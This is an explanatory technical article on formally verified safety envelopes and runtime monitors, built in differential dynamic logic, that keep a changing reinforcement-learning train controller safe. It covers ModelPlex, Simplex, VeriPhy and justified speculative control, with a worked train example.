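# Formally verified safety envelopes for reinforcement learning agents whose policies keep changing

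## A learning controller and the logic used to reason about it

Reinforcement learning builds controllers by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward later. A safety envelope is a list of the actions the agent may take in each state, together with a proof that no sequence of those actions leads to a state the designers want to rule out. The proof concerns only the list, so in principle the agent can keep learning without anyone redoing the proof.

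Suppose a neural network drives a train. Every night the operator retrains it on that day's journeys, to save energy or to brake more gently, so the controller is slightly different each morning. Yesterday's controller stopped the train in time at the end of every stretch of track it had permission to use. How much can the operator infer from that about the controller that tonight's retraining will produce?

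### Policies and policy updates

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. For the train, a state is roughly its position and speed. A policy may fix one action per state or give each action a probability. In small problems it can be a table, but more often it is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often millions of them. The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions that its current policy does not rank highest to find out what they lead to. A common method is to take a random action every so often. A policy update is any change to the parameters, whether from a single learning step or from an engineer installing a replacement network. Training therefore produces a long sequence of policies, and the train runs the latest one.

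Consecutive policies in that sequence can choose different actions in many states. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured this in two agents learning Atari video games. In both, a network estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the greedy policy takes the action with the highest estimate. The researchers compared the greedy actions before and after a single update, on states from the agent's stored experience. The action changed in about 9% of states for one agent and 6% for the other. Late in training, when scores had stopped improving, it still changed in around 5% of states per update. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in a tenth of all states, the median answer was 1,000, compared with a measured value of about one.

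The likely reason is that all states share the same parameters. A learning step adjusts them to fit a small batch of recorded experience (32 transitions in one of the two agents), which also changes the outputs for other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses this effect formally. When Schaul and colleagues replaced the deep network with a linear function, most of the churn disappeared. Near-ties between actions probably explain some of it, because an algorithm that widens the gap between the best action and the runner-up churned less. These experiments used video games with at most 18 actions, so the percentages do not transfer to a train. For a train too, however, a small update does not guarantee a small change in behaviour, and the change may occur in situations that the new data did not cover.

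Even for a controller that never changes, tests give limited evidence of safety. Platzer (2012) points out in *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* that one bad run can show that a system is unsafe, but no finite number of good runs can show that it is safe, because the system has infinitely many states and the tests visit only finitely many. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer go further and call it intractable to establish the safety of modern autonomous systems by testing alone. Retraining adds a second problem, because the good runs came from a different function than the one now in control.

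Proof handles the first gap better, but not the second. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) describes how to prove that one fixed neural network never picks an unsafe action in any state of a given region. It calls the numerical analysis behind the proof compute-intensive. The resulting theorem is about one setting of the parameters, so after an update it still holds for the old network but doesn't cover the one now running. An operator who retrains once a night could perhaps repeat the analysis each time, but an agent that learns while it acts leaves no such pause. One of the Atari agents, for example, updated every 16 frames of play.

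The alternative is to prove something about an object that stays fixed while the policy changes. This requires a language that can describe a train, its brakes and its permitted decisions precisely enough for a proof.

### Hybrid programs

A train's controller makes decisions at separate moments, and the train moves continuously between them. Systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous change are called hybrid systems. Differential dynamic logic (dL) is a logic for proving what holds after every run of such a system, which it describes as a hybrid program. A state assigns a real number to each variable, and a program's meaning is the set of pairs of states where the program can start in the first and end in the second. Hybrid programs are built from seven constructs.

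- **Assignment**, `x := e`. The variable x takes the value of the expression e, instantly, and nothing else changes.
- **Arbitrary assignment**, `x := *`. The variable takes some real number, and it could be any.
- **Test**, `?Q`. If the condition Q is true, the run continues with nothing changed. If it is false, the run breaks off and no longer counts.
- **Choice**, `α ∪ β`. The run follows either program α or program β.
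- **Sequence**, `α; β`. First α runs, and β starts when it has finished.
- **Repetition**, `α*`. The program α runs any number of times, including zero.
- **Differential equation with a domain**, `{x′ = f(x) & Q}`. The variables flow as the equation dictates, for any length of time, including none, so long as Q stays true. The flow may stop anywhere inside Q and may never leave it.

A failed test removes the run from the set of possible runs. Newcomers can mistake this for a model of a malfunction. A test after an arbitrary assignment restricts the value to a range. For example, `u := *; ?(−B ≤ u ≤ A)` sets the acceleration u to any value between full braking and full power. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (2025) always follows an arbitrary assignment with such a test. Tests at the start of the branches of a choice give the ordinary conditional, so "if Q then α else β" becomes `(?Q;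 α) ∪ (?¬Q; β)`.

None of the choices carries a probability, although textbooks describe learning agents' environments with probabilities. This is deliberate, because a safety proof has to cover everything that can happen, however unlikely. Fulton and Platzer argue that one cannot safely ignore a disturbance that occurs only 5% of the time, since it will occur over a long enough drive.

### The safety formula

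Two operators build formulas from a program α and a formula P. The box formula `[α]P` is true in a state if P holds after every run of α from that state, and is used to express safety. The diamond formula `⟨α⟩P` is true if P holds after at least one run, and is used to express that a system can reach a state where P holds. Either operator can be defined from the other, since P holds after some run exactly when it is false that "not P" holds after every run. A formula is valid if it is true in all states.

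A box formula says that a property holds after every run of a program, and for a typical hybrid program this also covers the states along the way. *Hybrid Dynamical Systems Logic and Its Refinements* (Platzer, 2024) explains that repetition can stop after any round and a differential equation at any instant, so every intermediate state is also the final state of some shorter run. If a train is past its limit for an instant, some run ends at that instant, and the box formula is false.

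The formula on which everything else rests has this shape:

`init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe`

The formula means that if the condition init holds at the start, the condition safe holds after every run of the control loop. In each repetition of the loop, the controller makes a decision (ctrl), and then the physical world moves until the next decision, as described by the part of the model called the plant (plant). The loop can repeat any number of times, so the guarantee does not expire after a thousand decisions or at the end of a journey.

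If ctrl were the exact computation of a particular policy, the proof would be about that policy alone, so verifiers usually leave ctrl nondeterministic. Prebet and colleagues give a deliberately simplified example of a car that must stay at a positive position p and can set its velocity v at will, with at most T seconds between decisions. Their ctrl is `v := *; ?(p + Tv > 0)`, which chooses any velocity that would still leave the car at a positive position T seconds from now. This program describes the set of velocities that a driver may choose from, and a proof about it covers every controller that stays in the set, including a neural network or a controller that chooses at random. Once proved safe, a program of this kind is called a safety envelope or control envelope. Designers try to make the envelope as wide as they can prove safe, because the controller can't use any safe behaviour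 outside it.

Nobody can check an unbounded number of rounds one by one, so the proof needs an invariant: a condition that holds at the start, implies safety, and still holds after any permitted action and the plant's response to it. For the cartoon car, p > 0 is enough, together with the assumption T > 0. The safety condition itself is usually too weak to be an invariant. A train at full speed one metre short of its limit has not overrun yet, but no action available to it can prevent the overrun, so a usable invariant must also require enough room to stop. Platzer's 2012 survey makes the same point with a car that brakes too late behind another. By the time it brakes, nothing within its physical limits can prevent the crash, and the bad decision was the earlier one to keep accelerating.

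KeYmaera X is the theorem prover for dL. Its developers put all correctness-critical reasoning in a core of about 2,000 lines of code and built the automatic proof search on top, so an error in the search can make it miss a proof but cannot make the prover accept an invalid one. No algorithm can decide every formula of the form above, so users combine automation with their own proof steps. According to *RDFdL* (2026), the tool is stronger on boxes than on diamonds, which suits safety work. Platzer lists several applications, including the Federal Aviation Administration's collision avoidance system ACAS X, obstacle avoidance for ground robots, and the Federal Railroad Administration's train control model.

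### The train

The following sections use an example from Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*. It is based on the European Train Control System, in which a train may move only within its movement authority, a stretch of track that a control centre grants it by radio. Beyond the end of the authority there may be another train or an open gate. Platzer and Quesel, in *European Train Control System*, found that the official specification did not state the conditions for safe braking, so they had to derive them from the physics. The small model used here keeps the end of the authority fixed, although in the real system it keeps moving ahead of the train.

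The train has position x, speed v and acceleration a, and its movement authority ends at position e. It can brake at rate B or accelerate at rate A, and at most T seconds pass between decisions. The clock t measures the time since the last decision.

```
init   ≡  A > 0 ∧ B > 0 ∧ T > 0 ∧ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
ctrl   ≡  (a := −B) ∪ (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
plant  ≡  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T ∧ v ≥ 0}
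safe   ≡  x ≤ e
```

The term v²/(2B) in init is the stopping distance. A train that brakes at rate B from speed v takes v/B seconds to stop and averages half its initial speed, so it travels v/B × v/2 = v²/(2B). So init requires positive constants and enough track to stop from the train's current position. Feng and colleagues use the same condition as the invariant.

In ctrl, braking has no test before it, so the train may always brake. A run is discarded when a test fails, so if every action could fail its test, there might be no runs left, and the box formula would be true only because nothing could contradict it. Feng and colleagues therefore ask for a separate proof of `⟨ctrl⟩ true`, meaning that some action is available in every state satisfying the invariant.

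Acceleration has to pass a test, whose left side is the place where the train would come to rest if it accelerated for the whole interval and then braked:

- x is where it is now.
- vT is how far its present speed carries it in T seconds.
- AT²/2 is the extra distance it gains by accelerating during that time.
- (v + AT)²/(2B) is the stopping distance from the speed it has then reached, v + AT.

Suppose, for illustration, that a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with B = 1 and A = 0.5 metres per second squared and T = 2 seconds. It needs 200 metres to stop, but to accelerate safely it needs 40 + 1 + 220.5 = 261.5 metres. If 210 metres remained and the designer had tested only the current stopping distance, the train would pass the test and accelerate. Two seconds later it would need 220.5 metres to stop but have only 169 left, so it would overrun the end of its authority by about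 50 metres even under full braking.

Multiplying out the square gives a required distance of v²/(2B) + A²T²/(2B) + (A/B)Tv + AT²/2 + vT. Platzer's *ETCS Verification* gives the point where braking must start in this form. Every term after the first contains T, so the extra 61.5 metres are needed because the controller cannot change its decision for T seconds. If it could react instantly, the required distance would be just the stopping distance, v²/(2B).

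The plant resets the clock and moves the train according to Newton's laws, with position changing at rate v and speed at rate a. Its domain contains two assumptions. The first, t ≤ T, means that the controller runs again within T seconds. The intervals can be irregular, but without some bound the train could accelerate forever between two decisions, and Platzer remarks that systems without one are rarely safe. The second, v ≥ 0, means that the train never rolls backwards. Braking is modeled as a constant negative acceleration, which would otherwise stop the train and then send it into reverse. The domain ends the motion at standstill, as a real brake does. This also fits railway rules, which forbid trains to reverse without clearance from track staff.

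Any condition in a domain is an assumption that the proof does not establish. Platzer's survey includes a formula stating that a car's speed never drops below zero. The formula is trivially valid when the domain includes v ≥ 0, but is no longer valid if that condition is removed. The bound on reaction time is also an assumption. If the onboard computer ever takes longer than T seconds to make a decision, the theorem remains true but no longer applies to that train.

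## How one proof covers every policy

The train's safety formula covers journeys of any length and any mixture of braking and acceleration, yet its proof fits on a page. Most of the proof concerns one quantity, the train's stopping point:

`S = x + v²/(2B)`

S is the point where the train would stop if it braked fully from now on. The invariant is S ≤ e, and it also assumes that A, B and T are positive. The program never changes A, B, T or e, so only S can change.

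### The proof

Induction over the rounds of the loop reduces the theorem to three claims: the invariant holds at the start, it implies x ≤ e, and one round of control and motion preserves it. The first claim holds because the condition init contains the invariant. The second holds because a square is never negative, so x ≤ x + v²/(2B) ≤ e.

The proof of preservation is a little longer. The controller is a choice between two branches, braking and accelerating, and dL has an axiom for choices, which Fulton and Platzer list in their slides: `[α ∪ β]P` is equivalent to `[α]P ∧ [β]P`. A property holds after every run of a choice exactly when it holds after every run of each branch, so the two branches can have separate proofs.

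Suppose the train brakes for t seconds. Its speed falls to v − Bt and its position becomes x + vt − Bt²/2, so the new stopping point is

`x + vt − Bt²/2 + (v − Bt)²/(2B) = x + v²/(2B)`

When the square is multiplied out, every term containing t cancels. Braking therefore doesn't change the stopping point, so if S ≤ e held before, it still holds.

Suppose instead that the train accelerates for t seconds. The stopping point becomes

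`x + vt + At²/2 + (v + At)²/(2B)`

which grows with t, because A is positive and v is at least zero. (The plant's domain requires v ≥ 0. From a state with negative speed the plant has no runs, so there is nothing to prove.) The domain also limits t to T, so the stopping point is furthest along when t = T. Setting t = T gives the left side of the test in ctrl, and the train could only accelerate because that test had found the value to be at most e. This completes the induction.

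The proof does not refer to a policy. It has one case for braking and one for accelerating, and neither depends on why the agent chose that action. As long as every executed action is either braking or an acceleration that passed its test, each round of the journey is a run of `ctrl; plant`. The whole journey is then a run of `(ctrl; plant)*`, and the theorem covers every such run. This holds even if the policy changes at every decision, is random, depends on earlier journeys, or comes from a training run that went badly wrong.

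*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) gives the general condition that a proof about a model also covers a real system if the system reaches only states that the model can reach. Its running example is a controller that must keep a water tank from overflowing. The proof covers a controller that lets in only half the permitted flow. It also covers one that runs more often than the model requires, but not one that runs less often.

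### The train in numbers

Let A = 1 and B = 2 metres per second squared, T = 1 second and e = 100 metres, with the train at x = 0. The stopping point is then x + v²/4, and the test for acceleration is

`x + v + 0.5 + (v + 1)²/4 ≤ 100`

At 17 metres per second the left side is 17 + 0.5 + 81 = 98.5, so the train may accelerate. At 18 metres per second the sum is 18 + 0.5 + 90.25 = 108.75, so the train may not accelerate. It is still safe at that speed, since it could stop within 81 metres, but another second of acceleration would make it unsafe.

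Suppose the policy is as reckless as possible and always proposes acceleration. Starting at 17 metres per second, its first proposal passes. One second later the train is at x = 17.5 with v = 18, and the test value is 126.25, so the train brakes instead. It stops 81 metres later, at x = 98.5, the value the test computed for the first proposal. On the way, the policy proposes acceleration nine times and fails the test each time.

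When the train is stopped at 98.5 metres, though, the test value is 99.25, so the train may accelerate again. It gains a little speed, fails the next test, and stops at 99.25 metres. There the test value is exactly 100, which still passes, so the train accelerates and brakes once more, stopping at 100 metres, the end of its authority. The test value is then 100.75, and every further proposal fails. The ride is uncomfortable under this policy, but the train never passes its limit.

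Now suppose the operator installs a different policy every second. The journey again starts at x = 0 and v = 17, with the stopping point at 72.25. A full second of acceleration moves the stopping point forward by 1.5v + 0.75 metres, and braking does not move it.

| Second | New policy's proposal | Stopping point after accelerating | Executed action | Position and speed afterwards | Stopping point afterwards |
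|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | brake | 98.5 | brake | 16 m, 15 m/s | 72.25 |
| 2 | accelerate | 95.5 | accelerate | 31.5 m, 16 m/s | 95.5 |
| 3 | accelerate | 120.25 | brake | 46.5 m, 14 m/s | 95.5 |
| 4 | brake | 117.25 | brake | 59.5 m, 12 m/s | 95.5 |
| 5 | accelerate | 114.25 | brake | 70.5 m, 10 m/s | 95.5 |

In the third second, the proposed acceleration would have carried the train about 20 metres past its limit, even with full braking afterwards. The same proposal had been harmless one second earlier. Each policy starts from the position and speed the previous one left, and the test needs only those two values, not a record of how earlier policies behaved.

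### Turning the envelope into a monitor

A proof about permitted actions protects the train only if something restricts the policy to those actions. A runtime check can do this, but it has to examine each proposed action before the train carries it out. Mitsch and Platzer explain why it isn't enough to check the formulas the designer already has. Checking the safety condition x ≤ e raises the alarm only after the train has overrun the limit. Checking the invariant S ≤ e is better but still too late, because once the stopping point lies beyond the limit, no action can bring it back.

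ModelPlex is the method that Mitsch and Platzer developed for deriving such a check from the verified model. It compares two states: the one before the controller ran (the pre-state) and the one that its decision would produce (the post-state). Plain variables such as a hold the values in the pre-state, and variables with a plus sign, such as a⁺, hold those in the post-state. The question is then whether the verified controller could have led from one to the other, which the diamond operator can express:

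`⟨ctrl⟩ (a = a⁺ ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ v = v⁺)`

The monitor's formula uses a diamond, so it is true if at least one run of ctrl turns the pre-state into the post-state. One such run is enough for the envelope to permit the decision. The safety theorem uses a box because every run has to be safe.

A train's computer can't evaluate this formula directly, since it contains a program with choices in it. ModelPlex therefore applies the axioms of dL to it, ahead of time, until only arithmetic is left. For the train this takes a few steps. Write Q for the test on acceleration, and look only at the variable a:

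```
⟨(a := −B) ∪ (?Q; a := A)⟩ a = a⁺
⟨a := −B⟩ a = a⁺   ∨   ⟨?Q; a := A⟩ a = a⁺
a⁺ = −B            ∨   (Q ∧ a⁺ = A)
```

The choice becomes an "or", the test becomes an "and", and the assignments become equations. The resulting formula, the controller monitor, is true if the proposed action is braking, or if the action is acceleration and the test holds in the current state. The complete formula also requires x⁺ = x and v⁺ = v, because a controller may choose an acceleration but must not alter the measured position or speed. It also requires v ≥ 0, so that the plant can run after the controller acts.

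Mitsch and Platzer prove that if the current state satisfies the invariant and the monitor evaluates to true, then the decision is a run of the verified controller, the invariant still holds after it, and the plant has at least one run from the resulting state. Whether the current state satisfies the invariant depends on whether the physics has behaved as modeled so far, which a companion formula, the model monitor, checks.

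A designer could write the train's monitor by hand, but mistakes are easy to make in larger models. Mitsch and Platzer give the example of the assignment `t := 0`, which sets the clock to zero just before the plant runs. A monitor for the whole round should check that the clock reads at least zero, because the clock has advanced by the end of the round, but a designer could easily check for exactly zero instead. Their tool derives the correct formula inside KeYmaera X, along with a proof that it is correct. They applied the method to five earlier case studies, including a European Train Control System model with eight control branches.

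Nearly all the time-consuming computation happens before the train leaves. Evaluating a finished monitor on concrete numbers takes time proportional to the length of its formula. Deciding whether a formula of this kind holds for all numbers can take doubly exponential time.

### False alarms

A true result from the monitor guarantees that the action is within the envelope, but a false result does not prove that the action was dangerous. ModelPlex may replace a formula with a stronger one that is easier to evaluate. The final monitor then implies the original condition but is not equivalent to it, so it can reject actions that the envelope permits. In the train example, every step above was an equivalence, so the monitor rejects exactly the actions that the envelope excludes. Feng and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists for any controller without loops, differential equations, quantifiers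 or unknown functions, so designers can avoid this source of false alarms in simple models.

The envelope can also be stricter than the situation requires. At x = 0 and 18 metres per second, the monitor rejects acceleration because the computer might take a full second to decide again. If the computer decided again after only half a second, the stopping point would then be at about 94.7 metres, which is safe.

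A monitor can also refuse safe actions because its model gives the controller too few choices. In the two-action model, a train that may not accelerate must brake fully. Feng and colleagues also describe a model in which the controller can choose any acceleration between −B and A. If the train responds exactly to its commands, coasting at 18 metres per second for a second and then braking would bring it to rest at 99 metres, so a monitor built from that model would permit it. Needless refusals like these waste time and energy, which can be a reason to verify a wider envelope, but they do not endanger the train.

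### Always having something to do

When the monitor rejects a proposal, the train still needs an action to take. If we deleted the braking branch from ctrl, the only action left would be acceleration after a successful test. The safety theorem would remain provable, but a train at x = 17.5 and 18 metres per second would have no permitted action. It would keep rolling at that speed while the monitor rejected every proposal.

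The separate proof that some action is always available, `Inv → ⟨ctrl⟩ true`, rules this out. Feng and colleagues show that this proof is also enough to construct a fallback, a computable function that returns a permitted action for any state satisfying the invariant. A computer can find the action by solving a decidable arithmetic problem, although that may be too slow to do at every decision. In practice, the proof nearly always names a permitted action, because that is the usual way to prove that one is available. For the train, that action is full braking, which is permitted without a test.

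The fallback has to meet the same standard as any other action. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) requires a proof that the fallback's output makes the controller monitor true in every state satisfying the invariant. The theorem about the envelope therefore covers the fallback, which needs no separate safety theorem. The fallback chooses the action for only one round, and the policy can make a new proposal at the next decision, as in the table above.

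A system can also offer the learner only the permitted actions, as justified speculative control does, instead of overwriting a rejected action. When the envelope contains only two actions, both approaches have the same effect. With a continuous range of accelerations, the effects can differ considerably, because the learner can choose to coast where an overwriting monitor would brake.

### An older design: Simplex

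Engineers were pairing untrusted controllers with trusted ones well before the idea was applied to reinforcement learning. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of lecture slides based on those of the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, which pairs a simple, highly reliable subsystem with a complex one that performs better but is less reliable. A safety check with switching logic decides which of the two controls the output. Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex more broadly as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

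Sorting a list illustrates the principle. An untrusted program sorts the list, and a checker confirms that the result is in order and contains the same items as the original. If the result fails the check or the program takes too long, a slow sorting routine that someone has proved correct sorts the list instead. The output is right whatever the untrusted program does, so its owner can replace it every day without redoing the proof.

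The Simplex architecture was designed partly for changing software safely while a control system is running, as Seto, Krogh and colleagues describe in *Dynamic control system upgrade using the Simplex architecture* (1998). A policy update is one such change, although a learning agent may make thousands for every one an engineer makes.

The main difference is where the safety check comes from. A sorted list is easy to check because the sort has already finished, but a controller's decision must be checked before it takes effect, so someone has to work out which decisions are still recoverable. ModelPlex derives that condition from the verified model and proves it correct. Mitsch and Platzer (2014) acknowledged the influence of Simplex by subtitling an earlier talk on *ModelPlex* "Simplex for Hybrid System Models". Fulton and Platzer, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, draw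 a similar contrast between Simplex and their own method, which carries over the proof about the trusted controller as well as the controller itself.

### From real numbers to machine code

The proof and the monitor are defined over real numbers, which have unlimited precision, but an onboard computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A rounding error could therefore let a value just above the limit pass the test. Proposals can come that close to the limit. At 99.25 metres, the reckless policy's proposal passed with no margin (100 ≤ 100).

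VeriPhy, built by Bohrer and colleagues, turns a verified dL model into machine code and proves each step. It first generates a second hybrid program, called a sandbox. In each round, the sandbox runs the untrusted controller, checks its decision with the controller monitor, substitutes the fallback if necessary, executes the result and reads the sensors again. In the sandbox for their robot example, the untrusted controller is an arbitrary assignment, `v⁺ := *`, so the safety theorem assumes only that the policy's choice is some number.

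To deal with rounding, the sandbox stores each quantity as two 32-bit whole numbers, a lower and an upper bound on the real value. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. A comparison's result is true if it holds for all values within the bounds, false if it fails for all of them, and unknown otherwise. Bohrer and colleagues prove that whenever the result is true, the comparison also holds for the real values. If the monitor's result is unknown, the sandbox uses the fallback.

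If the bounds on the train's position were even a millimetre apart, the comparison at 99.25 metres would return "unknown", and the train would stay there instead of creeping up to 100 metres. Rounding therefore produces another kind of false alarm, and the error is always on the side of caution.

The last step is to translate the sandbox into CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is proven to produce machine code that behaves as the source program prescribes. Combining the steps, Bohrer and colleagues prove a theorem about the executable itself: the system remains in a safe state as long as the executable does not report a departure from the physical model or run out of memory.

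They tested the result on a small wheeled robot that drove towards an obstacle from 75 centimetres away at up to 25 centimetres per second. One controller behaved correctly, and another accelerated to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 centimetres. The 32 bits of precision were ample, since the largest distance, measured in micrometres, fitted into 20. Neither controller was learned. The proof doesn't distinguish learned controllers from others, but the experiment doesn't show how often a learning agent would trigger the fallback.

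Several things remain that the user has to trust. Bohrer and colleagues list most of them:

- The core code of two general-purpose theorem provers, Isabelle/HOL and HOL4, about 12,000 lines in all, and the translation of definitions from one to the other.
- A hand-written program that reads in the proofs.
- The solvers that settle questions of real arithmetic within the proofs.
- Memory isolation, which means that the untrusted controller cannot overwrite the sandbox's data.
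- The drivers for sensors and motors, which the user supplies and which must report and do what the specification requires.

Memory isolation matters especially when the untrusted controller is a learning system, because an ordinary bug in a large machine-learning library could corrupt a monitor that shares its memory. The theorem would then no longer describe the running program. Bohrer and colleagues assume isolation and refer to separate work on verifying it.

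### The argument in six premises

In their slides, Fulton and Platzer give two possible reasons why a program that was proved safe might still fail. Either the proof was wrong or the model was not accurate enough. When a policy keeps changing, it helps to divide the assumptions more finely. The claim that the train stays safe through every policy update rests on six premises.

1. The safety theorem and the monitor are correct.
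2. In every state that satisfies the invariant, some action is permitted.
3. Every action that the system executes has passed the monitor.
4. The physical world stays within the behaviour that the plant describes.
5. The envelope stays fixed while the policy changes.
6. The formula "safe" expresses what the designers meant by safety.

Together, these premises support an induction over the system's whole life. If the invariant holds now, some action is permitted (2), and the system executes a permitted one (3). The world responds as modeled (4), so by the theorem the invariant holds at the next decision (1). The same envelope still applies at that decision (5), so the argument repeats. The invariant implies the formula "safe" at every point (1), and if that formula captures what the designers meant, the system is also safe in their sense (6). None of the premises refers to the policy's parameters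 or requires the policy to perform well.

The case for premise 1 is strong. Readers can check the train's proof on paper, and for larger models they can rely on more than one program. KeYmaera X can export a finished proof to be rechecked by an independent checker, which is itself verified in Isabelle/HOL. An error in the logical reasoning would have to get past both programs. Bohrer and colleagues' proofs had around 200,000 steps, and rechecking the one for the robot took 6.5 seconds. Arithmetic is the weaker point, because the checker accepts the solvers' answers without checking them. Bohrer and colleagues considered solvers that produce checkable proofs, but found that making them fast enough was still an open problem.

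Policy updates do not weaken this premise, because retraining cannot make a valid theorem false. But they could expose an existing mistake. A cautious policy might never reach the states where a faulty monitor gives the wrong answer, while a later policy might visit them every day because they bring a higher reward. Years of safe operation under earlier policies would therefore be weak evidence that the monitor is correct, and confidence in it has to come from the proof.

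Premise 2 is also a theorem, so designers can prove it before the system is switched on. Feng and colleagues' framework generates the formula automatically. If the motion follows polynomial formulas in time, as the train's does, and the model contains no unknown functions, a computer can always decide whether the formula is valid. Fulton and Platzer's safety theory also handles models without this property, but they say such models "are often broken".

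The proof guarantees a permitted action only in states that satisfy the invariant, and for some systems it is hard to find a useful invariant that always leaves a permitted action. A train can stop as its fallback, but an aeroplane in flight would have to use a manoeuvre that remains safe throughout and leaves another safe manoeuvre available afterwards. Prebet and colleagues give applications without an obvious fallback as one reason to verify the neural network itself, although this requires a new proof after every update.

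## Justified speculative control

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, presented at the 2018 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, Fulton and Platzer connected a dL proof to a learning agent through an algorithm called justified speculative control (JSC). They describe JSC as the first approach to provably safe reinforcement learning. That claim is slightly too broad, since shielding, a related method that works on finite models, appeared at the same conference, and researchers had already restricted learners to actions they believed to be safe. But JSC seems to be the first method that applies a computer-checked proof about continuous motion to an agent while it learns.

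### The algorithm

JSC treats the learner as two functions. The function `choose` picks one action from a set it receives, and the function `update` revises the learner's stored data after each step. In Q-learning, the method in Fulton and Platzer's experiments, the learner stores a table with an estimate of future reward for each state-action pair. `choose` usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and `update` corrects one entry of the table. *Safe AI for CPS* describes these two functions as its whole interface to the learning process.

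JSC also needs two monitors: the controller monitor described above, CM, and the model monitor, MM, which looks back over the round that has just ended. MM takes the previous state, the executed action and the current state, and is true only if the verified model allows that whole transition, physics included. For the train, it amounts to this formula:

```
(a = −B ∨ (Q ∧ a = A))  ∧  0 ≤ t ≤ T  ∧  v ≥ 0  ∧  v⁺ ≥ 0
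∧  v⁺ = v + at  ∧  x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2
```

As before, Q is the test on acceleration, evaluated here in the previous state. The last two equations are the solution of the plant's differential equations.

The algorithm is then a short loop:

```
1   previous := start;  current := start;  action := NOP
2   while current is not a final state:
3       if MM(previous, action, current):
4           options := {u ∈ A : CM(current, u)}
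5       else:
6           options := A
7       action := choose(options)
8       previous := current
9       current := E(previous, action)
10      update(previous, action, current)
```

NOP means "do nothing". Doing nothing and staying in the same state counts as a fit under MM, so the first round always goes to line 4. A is the set of all actions available to the learner, and E is the environment, which turns a state and an action into the next state.

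Suppose the train from the earlier numerical example has just accelerated for one second, starting at x = 0 with a speed of 17 metres per second. The model predicts a position of 17.5 metres and a speed of 18. If the sensor readings match, line 3 succeeds. In line 4, acceleration fails its test, so the learner has to brake, whatever its table contains. One second later the train is at 34.5 metres with a speed of 16, and the learner updates itself on this experience. It never proposed the forbidden acceleration, so the monitor had nothing to overwrite, and the record passed to `update` contains the action the train carried out.

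If the sensors instead reported a speed of 16 after that second of acceleration, the reading would not fit the model. Line 6, which should never run when the world fits the model, would then let the learner choose any action, including those the proof excludes. This is the speculation in the algorithm's name, and whether it is wise depends on what an agent should do once its model has failed.

Fulton and Platzer's own listing contains a small mistake. It stores the last action in a variable that starts as "do nothing" and never changes, so, read literally, line 3 would check every transition as if the agent had done nothing. Their formal definition uses the action the agent took, and so does the version above.

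### Three sequences and a theorem

Pseudocode has no exact meaning that a proof could refer to, so Fulton and Platzer restate the algorithm as a learning process, which consists of three sequences:

- s₀, s₁, s₂, … are the states at successive decisions, and s₀ satisfies init.
- u₀, u₁, u₂, … are the actions.
- L₀, L₁, L₂, … are the learned models. Each Lᵢ is everything the learner has stored at step i, such as a Q-table or the parameters of a neural network.

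In the terms used so far, Lᵢ determines the policy at step i, and the step from Lᵢ to Lᵢ₊₁ is a policy update. Three equations link the sequences:

```
uᵢ    =  choose_Lᵢ({u ∈ A : specOK(u, s, i)})
sᵢ₊₁  =  E(uᵢ, sᵢ)
Lᵢ₊₁  =  update(Lᵢ, sᵢ, uᵢ)

specOK(u, s, i)  ≡  CM(u, sᵢ) ∨ ¬MM(sᵢ₋₁, uᵢ₋₁, sᵢ)
```

The condition specOK combines lines 3 to 6 of the loop into one formula. If the last transition fitted the model, MM is true and an action is acceptable only if CM is true for it. Otherwise, MM is false and every action is acceptable. MM counts as true at the first step, when there is no last transition.

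The theorem also needs a definition of an accurately modeled environment. An environment E is accurately modeled if, for every state s and every action u that the controller ctrl could take in s, the plant can lead from the resulting state to E(s, u). Because the definition covers only permitted actions, the model may be quite wrong about what happens when a train accelerates after failing its test; an agent restricted to permitted actions never does this. The plant must include the next state among the possible ones, but it need not predict that state exactly. The train's plant, for example, allows any interval up to T between two decisions.

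Textbook environments are random, while E gives one outcome per action. This difference matters little. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) uses a version for random environments, in which the plant must include every next state with a probability above zero.

The sequences record only the moments of decision, so they leave out the motion in between. The train never rolls backwards, so if it is within its limit at one decision, it was within it all the way there. For other systems, one must also assume that the motion between decisions follows the plant, not just that it ends in a state the plant allows.

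By Theorem 1, if the safety formula `init → [(ctrl; plant)*] safe` is valid and the environment model is accurate, every state that JSC reaches satisfies `safe`.

### The induction

Fulton and Platzer leave the proof to a technical report and say only that it uses the loop invariant. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) gives a similar proof for a later algorithm that keeps several candidate models at once. With a single model, the argument is short and carries two facts from each decision to the next: the current state satisfies the invariant, and the last transition passed the model monitor.

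Both hold at the start, since MM counts as true and s₀ satisfies init, which implies the invariant. Now suppose both hold at step i.

1. MM is true, so specOK reduces to CM, and the set that `choose` receives contains only permitted actions.
2. `choose` returns some element uᵢ of that set. Because CM is true for uᵢ, taking it is a run of ctrl.
3. The environment is accurately modeled, so the next state sᵢ₊₁ is one that the plant can reach.
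4. A permitted action followed by the plant preserves the invariant, so sᵢ₊₁ satisfies it and is therefore safe.
5. The transition from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is one that the model allows, so MM is true at the next decision.

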